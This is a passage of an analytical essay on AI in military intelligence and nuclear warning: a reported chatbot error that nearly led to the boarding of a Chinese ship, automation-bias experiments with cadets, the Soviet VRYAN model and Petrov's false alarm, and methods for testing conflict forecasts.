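People also have less time to check what these systems produce. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. In the war with Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also cite research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more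 than 2,000 support staff. If 1,000 possible targets came in every day and everyone worked ten hours, 2,000 people could spend a total of 20 working hours on each target, while 20 people could spend 12 minutes. The software does much of what the larger staff did, so the shorter time need not mean worse results, but far fewer people might notice that something looks odd.

A strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people and led to a dispute about who had failed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Maven project, said a command has no excuse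 for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, leaving few people trained to do that work. The software and the shortage of trained people could both have contributed, since software that finds targets faster gives those few people more to check.

### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of a chatbot's error reaching a military operation comes from the same war. In spring 2026, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

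The error began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), which follows CNN's account closely, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

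Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake and that AI had been used. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

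The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that officials stopped the operation before anything happened at sea and that the ship continued its voyage. Boarding it would have been a serious act against a nuclear power, but "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, because nobody can know whether China would have responded with force.

The account depends entirely on unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. It's also unclear what prompted the closer look. A rule may have required one before any boarding, in which case the checks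 worked, though very late, or an officer may have happened to become suspicious, which would have been luck.

The cause of the chatbot's error is not public either, so the incident can't show that the model was biased. The model may have confused two ships, misread an ambiguous entry, or associated a Chinese ship near Iran with nuclear weapons, much as some language models associate certain countries with constantly worsening war. Investigators could test for bias by giving the chatbot the same manifest many times, half the time with a Danish ship's name on it. Finding nuclear parts mainly on the Chinese ship would be evidence of bias, while answers that varied regardless of the name would make the error look more random. Either kind of error could have reached the same commanders through the same steps.

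Retellings of the story differ on who combined the secret and public information, which affects who made the mistake. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds. In Report.az's version, the chatbot put them together itself. An analyst who had chosen the material would at least have known what the conclusion was based on, but if the chatbot found it, the conclusion may have rested on documents the analyst never opened.

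Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays officials' statements to CNN about the conditions in which the analyst worked. They said that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the output. Some said the technology was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and one remark was that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the technology without enough scrutiny. One source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

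Even rare failures matter when a system has many users. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false report that nobody caught, ten million prompts would produce ten. Most prompts probably concern routine office work, so the danger depends on how many involve intelligence or targets.

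### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it is better than their own judgement.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They had a guide to three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

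After their first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds, while a control group received no recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They found a nonlinear relationship between knowledge of AI and automation bias, in which people who knew a little about AI were more prone to the bias than those who knew a lot. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

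Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Samotin, later repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures on AI advice cover only the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

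| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

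The third row understates the problem because it includes trials in which the advice was right, about half the total. The fourth row includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

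Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their results give little support to the role of AI experience, because after they adjusted for other factors, people's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public scored barely better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Cadets were right more than three times in four, so they had better reason to keep their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores removes only part of this difference in skill, because a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure.

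Participants in the experiment also showed little sign of trusting machines more than people. Both groups changed their answers only slightly more often after advice from an AI than from a human analyst, and neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what is labelled as automation bias in the table may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The figures of about 45% in the last row are weak evidence that either group distrusted AI, or that participants were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. The researchers count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so someone who was right at first and then received correct advice apparently counts as having rejected it. The totals fit this reading. The public had 1,592 trials with AI advice, which was correct in roughly 800 of them, and the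 researchers counted 718 rejections of correct advice. People are unlikely to have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations, and most probably just agreed with the advice.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to this description. It makes sense to trust a well-tested system more in real life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on accuracy, because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right. This less prominent result may be more relevant to the Chinese ship, because an official format can have the same effect on trained readers if it suggests that someone has checked a report when nobody has.

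Commanders also face a harder problem than the cadets, who could compare the advice with a picture. An officer who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear parts can't see the cargo. The study did not test what people do when a system fails to raise an alert, and its participants knew that no one would die if they were wrong. Experienced officers may also behave differently from students in their early twenties.

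In a Wharton business school study described by Defense One (2026), people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's usual way of responding had the same effect as giving people evidence for what they already believed. It left them more confident but "no closer to the truth", according to the researchers, quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). An analyst who already suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear cargo might ask a chatbot whether an item on the manifest could be a centrifuge part. If the chatbot lists reasons why it could be, she will become more certain, even if it has added no evidence about this ship.

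Better models may not solve the problem, because people check reliable systems less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 10% of its reports and analysts catch 80% of them, so that 2% of all reports reach commanders with a mistake. A new version makes mistakes in only 2% of reports, but analysts trust it more and catch only 10% of them. Commanders now receive mistakes in 1.8% of reports, almost as many as before, even though the tool makes a fifth as many.

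An officer may also accept a wrong output because the rules require it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standing procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They make a similar point about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a target were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would have made little difference.

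### Two reports from one model

Officials often look for a second source before they act. This is a good habit, but it can mislead them badly if both sources used the same model.

Suppose an official initially puts the chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. She then receives a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the ship really has such parts as it is if the ship does not. Her new odds are the old ones multiplied by ten:

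1/99 × 10 = 10/99

Odds of 10/99 are a probability of about 9%. A second report of the same strength multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100/99, a probability of about 50%. But the second multiplication is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. If both reports repeat one model's answer, the second adds no evidence and the probability is still about 9%.

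| Reports received | If all are independent | If all repeat one model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

An official who would order a boarding at 50% would therefore do so after two reports, although the correct figure is still 9%.

Two models may share only some of their errors, but even partial overlap makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each model flags 80% of ships that carry weapons parts and 8% of those that do not. If the models are independent, both will flag 64% of the ships with parts and only 0.64% of those without, so agreement multiplies the odds that a ship carries parts by 100. Now suppose that when one model wrongly flags a ship, the other does too in half of the cases. Both will then flag 4% of the ships without parts. If both still flag 64% of the ships with parts, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 16, which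 gives a probability of about 14%. That is much closer to the figure for a single model than to the 50% for independent models.

Two reports can come from the same source without anyone noticing. Analysts in two commands may ask the same chatbot, or an ally may use an American report as evidence in its own report and send that back. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they may share errors, as AI weather models trained on the same historical data tended to do. Even a government tool may not be an independent check on a commercial one. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

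The news coverage of the Chinese ship has the same weakness as evidence. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) both attribute the story to CNN, as do the other outlets, so all of them rely on CNN's sources. Retelling even seems to have added a source, since Report.az attributes both "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, while The Indian Express attributes them to two.

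In the case of the ship, the analyst's second use of AI added no evidence either. It only changed how the first answer looked. A useful second check would have drawn on something the chatbot had not used, such as a photograph of the cargo or records from the port where it was loaded. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure would be much less useful. A check against new evidence can also lower the estimate. If a search of port records is ten times as likely to find nothing when a ship is innocent as when it is guilty, finding nothing lowers the probability from 9% back to 1%.

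### When people stop believing warnings

Officials who have learned to distrust a system may ignore a correct warning. Suppose a model raises an alert before 80 of 100 escalations, but most of its alerts are false. If false alarms led officials to act on only a quarter of all alerts, they would respond to 20 of the escalations. A higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. The model might then catch only 50 escalations, but if officials acted on 90% of its alerts, they would respond to 45.

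An agency can allow for officials losing trust after false alarms when it sets its warning threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 5% probability of a crisis. If every false alarm also makes officials ignore later warnings, and this makes it twice as bad, the threshold rises to almost 10%. It is hard to find out how quickly officials lose trust, which probably depends on whether anyone told them to expect false alarms.

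A run of false alarms is weaker evidence against a warning system than it feels. If each alert independently has a 14% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are wrong is 0.86^10, or about 22%. An official who gave up on the system after ten false alarms could therefore be abandoning one that was working as expected.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, though. Suppose the official initially thought it equally likely that 14% of the system's alerts would be right or that only 1% would, which is no better than picking places at random. Ten false alarms in a row are about four times as likely at the 1% rate, so her confidence in the 14% rate should fall from 50% to about 20%. But she should leave out any alerts that led officials to prevent the violence, because those were not false alarms.

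Fear of blame may also lead officials to ignore warnings. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An official who sends mediators to a district that stays peaceful has to justify the expense, while one who ignores a warning can say afterwards that most such warnings come to nothing. In a military crisis, officers can instead feel pressure to act on a warning if they fear that waiting will leave them open to attack.

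In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation described a narrower failure, in which crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. On either account, the crew should have trusted the system. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was right to distrust his in 1983, when he judged a missile alarm to be false. Training people to trust machines less would have made Petrov's decision easier, but it would not have prevented the Vincennes from shooting down the airliner.

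## Nuclear warning: the Soviet VRYAN model and present plans

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model called VRYAN. It gave Soviet political leaders a score that tracked whether the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough for the United States to attack it. This was a slower kind of warning than the one Stanislav Petrov faced, when he had minutes to judge whether American missiles were in the air. VRYAN did not use machine learning. Specialists designed it and presumably chose its weights themselves, since there had never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from. Even so, it had faults in its data, design and objective, all of which could make an American attack look more likely than it was.

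### A score for Soviet weakness

Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the US president. The US government released a censored version in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model.

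The model contained 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not know what they were, but they reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model then expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

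score = 100 × Soviet power / US power

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | Equal to the United States |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell. According to one passage in the board's report, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the words just before that claim, so readers can't tell who made it or how sure that person was. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had prepared any plans based on the model's results.

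KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The score measured only relative strength, so any Soviet decline relative to the United States counted as greater danger. If Soviet power stayed the same while American power grew by a third, the score would fall from 60 to 45, three quarters of the way from safe to critical. This would happen even if all the growth came from selling more cars and computers and no American official had considered war. The model used relative weakness as a proxy for American intentions, much as the hospital algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness.

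The premise can be tested against at least one historical case. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. One case can't disprove the premise, but anyone who builds a model on it ought to explain the case. There is no mention of such a test in the board's description.

The Second World War was also a doubtful guide to nuclear war, because factories and manpower mattered in a war that lasted six years, but missiles could destroy both countries in under an hour. The fear of a surprise attack had some basis. The board cited American simulations suggesting that Soviet forces, if caught by surprise, could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Soviet planners had good reason to worry about that weakness, but it was not evidence that anyone planned to exploit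 it.

The model was also hard to correct from experience. If a year passed without an attack, its operators could say that the score had not yet fallen far enough or that Soviet vigilance had deterred the Americans.

### Officers who found what Moscow asked for

VRYAN was also the name of a worldwide search for signs of an attack, which historians usually call RYaN. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it in May 1981. He told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, lists tasks that included checking the level of blood held in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. Later requests covered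 slaughterhouses, post offices and, in the United States, the movement of jewellery and rare paintings.

None of the political officers working on the search in London believed an attack was imminent, according to the board, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 the office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the office reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled the report out as especially interesting.

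Reports like these arrived without context and usually without a named source, so headquarters could not easily see how weak they were. Suppose 50 offices each notice 20 ordinary events and one odd one, and report only the odd one. Headquarters receives 50 warning signs and no reports of the 1,000 ordinary events. It then becomes more worried and asks for more signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called this a vicious circle.

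From 1983, Moscow required a report every two weeks even when there was nothing new. This rule could have helped by putting the uneventful weeks on record, but officers in London often failed to send the reports, and Moscow praised officers who found something.

By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of looking unusual in a normal month, about 15 would do so each month on average, for no important reason. An analyst who did not know this could easily mistake them for signs of a crisis. The indicators were also not independent. Schaefer and colleagues note that a large military exercise could set off several at once, including troop flights, protective clothing and changes in communications.

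In the same collection, Fischer, a retired CIA officer, observes that the KGB and its East German partners do not seem to have ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights. The files don't show how many indicators would have amounted to a warning. Jones, a specialist in nuclear history, is less dismissive because he thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than the short list that Gordievsky published. For example, the catalogue had led observers to two aircraft equipped to carry the president during a nuclear war.

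No public document shows how much the officers' reports, such as those on blood drives, affected the score of 45. Some reports probably reached the computer model, since the board wrote that even innocuous information entered "the data base".

### How much influence VRYAN had

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet forces reacted far more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and suspended other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It added that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge", and US intelligence saw no large-scale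 mobilisation.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc and finds that RYaN was still "a fledgling research and development project" during the exercise. It also quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov feared that the Americans wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to submit without fighting, which was a serious concern but a different one from the one VRYAN was supposed to measure.

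In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepts the main conclusion of Miles's article and warns against relying on American archives to learn what Soviet leaders thought. The board's report looked authoritative when it appeared in 2015 because it had been secret and high-level, but the board did not have the Warsaw Pact files that Miles used. The board had interviewed American and British officials, and it recommended that the government question Soviet ones.

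The East German files mostly support Miles's account of the timing. East Germany, which the KGB regarded as a major source of foreign intelligence, did not begin systematic collection for RYaN until 1985. The KGB created a special division for the work in July 1984, after the most tense period had passed, and had filled only 50 of its 300 posts. Monthly reports continued until April 1989, long after relations had improved. Schaefer and colleagues quote the last head of the KGB, who dismissed the project as "a sort of window dressing".

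Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for both a computer model, which could have been running since 1979, and the worldwide search for signs, which was still taking shape in 1983. But the evidence for the model is thin. The board placed it in the KGB, while Gordievsky described a large model in the Ministry of Defence. East Germany's spy chief doubted that the Soviets would get their planned computer applications to work.

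The evidence that many Soviet officials worried about a surprise attack is much stronger than the evidence that VRYAN made them worry. Andropov ordered the search because he was already concerned. A 1988 US intelligence estimate, which the board quoted, said only that the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

### Americans who expected nothing to change

American analysts, by contrast, tended to discount signs that Soviet leaders feared war. In two national intelligence estimates, issued in May and August 1984, they concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States and that their talk of war was propaganda. The analysts considered each unusual Soviet action separately and found an ordinary reason for nearly every one.

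The board found several faults in this work. After Able Archer, analysts had assumed that Soviet units they had no information about were not on higher alert, which treats missing data as a zero. They also relied on the absence of a force-wide Soviet alert without explaining that nobody had seen one since the Second World War. In the estimates, analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions, yet expressed strong confidence about what its leaders believed.

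Other evidence should have lowered that confidence. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a list of unusual Soviet measures and argued that propaganda alone could not explain the expensive ones. That year the Soviet army kept its trucks out of the harvest for the first time since the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, still found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American attack, because he judged their fears by what he knew of American intentions, which made the idea preposterous to him.

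The board called this mirror-imaging. It named a preference for continuity as a second risk, because the safest forecast is always that tomorrow will be like today. An internal intelligence review had found both habits in earlier failures. Conflict models that forecast peace wherever there was peace last month have the second weakness, even though their average scores are good.

If Miles is right, however, the American analysts were closer to the truth than the board was. The board preferred to read the unusual Soviet actions as one pattern, even though some had harmless explanations. Moscow had made a similar choice when it collected signs of an American attack. But the board's criticism of how the analysts worked does not depend on whether the scare was real, because analysts can reach the right conclusion with more confidence than their evidence supports.

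### A probability and a cost for each scenario

The board proposed that on the most serious questions, analysts should set out every major interpretation and give each one two weights: the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

The board suggested three scenarios for 1984, and the numbers below are invented to show how its method works.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss if wrongly rejected | Probability × loss |
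|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet war talk was propaganda | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rivals in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Soviet leaders really feared a first strike | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |

If a report gave only the most likely answer, the president would read that the Soviet fear was propaganda. The last column shows why he should still prepare for real fear, such as by making military exercises less provocative. He would lose little by doing so if the fear was false, but if it was real and he ignored it, an exercise could help to start a war. The board also wanted estimates to list future developments that would change the analysts' minds.

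The same arithmetic, applied carelessly, could have justified VRYAN. A Soviet planner might give an American attack a 1% chance and a loss of 10,000, for an expected loss of 100, and conclude that he had to act. But as with alerts about conflict, the right threshold depends on the response. Sending submarines to sea does little harm if no attack is coming. Striking first would cause a nuclear war in the 99% of cases where no attack was coming, so its expected loss would be 9,900. Most of these numbers would be guesses, but officials could at least see and dispute them.

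### From forecasts of war to missiles in the air

VRYAN was meant to identify a dangerous period months or weeks ahead, whereas a missile warning system determines whether missiles are in flight now. According to the board, the Soviet Union completed its satellite coverage of American land-based missile fields in 1983, which raised its warning of a launch from about 13 minutes to about 30. By Soviet calculations, the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's actual range of 1,800 km was too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km.

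On the night of 26 September 1983, the new satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

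Petrov could not launch anything himself, so nobody knows whether a different report from him would have led to war. Senior officers might have waited for radar confirmation. Torigian notes that the details remain controversial, but that Soviet officials may have hesitated to believe their warning system because they thought an attack politically unlikely. If so, their political judgement, which VRYAN was supposed to inform, helped to prevent a disaster because it was less alarming than VRYAN's assessments.

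A forecast of war affects how officers should interpret an alarm, and a biased forecast can therefore do harm even when the satellites work as usual. Suppose a detector catches every attack but also gives one false alarm a year, or a 1 in 52 chance each week. For a single alarm:

chance that the alarm is real = chance of attack / (chance of attack + chance of false alarm)

| Situation | Chance of attack that week | Chance that an alarm is real |
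|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1 in 52,000 | 0.1% |
| Serious crisis | 1 in 100 | 34% |
| Same crisis, with a forecast ten times too high | 1 in 10 | 84% |

Given the same satellite signal, an officer who knew the true risk in the crisis would think the alarm was probably false, while one who relied on the inflated forecast would think it was probably real.

### Learning to detect an attack that has never happened

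Missile warning is a harder problem for machine learning than conflict prediction. Wars are rare, but conflict models have at least some outbreaks to learn from, while a detector of nuclear missile attacks has no past attacks to learn from.

Satellites have recorded decades of clouds, fires and reflected sunlight, as well as missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles fired in wars, but no nuclear attack. Developers can use these recordings to teach a model what a rocket engine looks like and to measure how often it gives a false alarm in ordinary conditions, but they can't use them to measure its recall, the share of real nuclear attacks it would detect.

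A model trained almost entirely on test launches might learn features that attacks don't share. Armed forces usually launch test missiles one or two at a time, often from the same few sites and with advance notice. The model might use those locations to identify a launch. It could then be slow to recognise hundreds of missiles rising from other places, perhaps while an enemy jammed the sensors.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, varying the number of missiles, their paths, the weather and the condition of the sensors. If a detector catches all of 1,000 independent simulated attacks, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of attacks like those in the simulation. This estimate doesn't apply to attacks that the simulation left out. If the simulation's designers share the belief that a first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, the detector may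 never learn to recognise a strike with five.

The simulator can also omit the causes of false alarms. A detector trained before 1983 on clear skies and perfect rocket plumes might have mistaken sunlit clouds for missiles, as the Soviet satellites did. Engineers can now include reflected sunlight, but only because they know about it. They also have to check that a filter for sunlit clouds doesn't hide a real missile rising in front of one.

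Simulated attacks can cause false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario of a large Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. A model trained on simulated attacks could be especially likely to mistake such a scenario for a real attack, because it would look like the examples the model had learned to classify as attacks.

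### What AI might change

Very little is public about AI in nuclear warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US command responsible for nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help to process information and speed up decisions but must not make the decisions itself. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published which models, if any, handled its missile warnings in 2025 or 2026, what data they were trained on or how often they were wrong. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that language models are used in military intelligence work, but not that they are used in missile detection. Any account of how AI performs in missile detection must therefore be inferred from other systems and from what officials say they want.

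AI could plausibly help with nuclear warning. A model could compare every satellite and radar signal with millions of past ones, equally well at any hour. It might recognise a reflection in seconds and leave officials more time to think. The extra time would matter a great deal, since the board estimated that Soviet leaders would in most circumstances have had no more than ten minutes to decide on a response. AI could also draft several explanations of an enemy's behaviour for analysts who tend to settle on one.

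Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean fewer disasters, though. If AI reduced false alarms from one a year to one in ten years, the chance that an alarm in the serious crisis was real would rise from 34% to 84%. Officials who might reasonably dismiss an alarm at 34% might reasonably believe one at 84%. About one in six such alarms would still be false, and those would be more dangerous because officials would be more willing to act on them. Automation bias could make this worse. So could using one model to interpret both the satellite and the radar data, because the two sources would no longer be independent.

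If AI saves three minutes, leaders can use them to check the alarm, but military planners might instead shorten the time allowed for a decision, which would cancel the gain. Faster detection also would not correct a biased forecast of war. A modern version of VRYAN could process every newspaper in the world instead of relying on officers in London, and still treat weakness as a sign of attack if its designers designed it to do so.

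### Human control and its limits

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the following month made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. Russia had made no matching public pledge by then.

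The 2022 pledge covers actions that inform a decision, so it should apply to at least some warning systems, although it does not specify what people must do. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have kept the decision under human control. Both are political commitments without inspections, and outsiders could hardly verify them because the software and procedures are secret.

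Humans already controlled the use of Soviet nuclear weapons in 1983. The board thought that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise it, and that in an emergency the general secretary might have to decide alone. Andropov, the general secretary that autumn, was seriously ill with kidney disease.

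## Testing for bias and rules for use

A leader who keeps control of a decision still has to judge how far to trust the system's warning. She needs to know how often the system has been wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about some places than others. Developers can measure both, but they benefit from good results and choose what to publish. An outside evaluator would have less incentive to make the system look accurate.

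### A test that outsiders could run

The evaluator should collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Randahl and Vegelius report that the organisers of the second VIEWS competition stored the entries securely until the outcomes were known. Forecasts for past years are a weaker test, because developers already know what happened. According to Hegre and colleagues, one entry used, for each country, the amount of history that minimised its error in the test years, so its scores for those years are probably better than they would be on new data.

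The evaluator also has to set the rules in advance, including the definition of an event, the scores, the regions and the simple forecasts used as baselines. The VIEWS organisers added some baselines late, on the advice of an independent scoring committee. They decided not to judge the entries against these late baselines because the teams had not known about them from the start.

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. PRIO reported in February 2025, partway through the live year, that a benchmark that reuses recent death tolls was leading both the country and local rankings. In *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), however, two models that read news-agency text had F1 scores almost twice as high as a similar baseline's when forecasting one month ahead. A larger language model in the same study did substantially worse than the baseline.

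Next, the evaluator reports precision, recall and calibration separately for each region and each level of media coverage. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, discloses in *Conflict Forecast* (2024) that half of its warning tool's conflict predictions are false positives. This is more candid than most such pages, but a user in a peaceful country still can't tell how likely an alert there is to be right. Half of all predictions could be correct even if nearly all predictions of new outbreaks are false, because predictions about existing wars are usually correct.

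An evaluator who chooses regions after seeing the results can make almost any model look good or bad. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS model predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells, and a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted them in 8. The actual number of such cells was 7. This is a useful local check on VIEWS, but it covers one border over six months, in a paper that promotes a competing approach. The totals also don't show whether ShapeFinder's eight cells were the right ones.

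Finally, the evaluator checks the results against a source that the developers did not use in training. For VIEWS, which is trained to predict UCDP's death tolls, this rules out ACLED, which PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) lists among the system's inputs. ACLED and UCDP also draw on much of the same news. A military log, a household survey or interviews in randomly chosen districts would be more independent. Statistical corrections for unreported events are a worse substitute because they depend on assumptions that the test is supposed to check.

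Anyone could run most of this test on VIEWS because its forecasts and code are public, but obtaining the independent record would be expensive.

### How many events each comparison needs

The table gives rough sample sizes for an evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Comparison | True values | Cases needed |
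|---|---|---|
| Recall in two regions | 80% and 40% | 23 events in each |
| Recall in two regions | 80% and 60% | 82 events in each |
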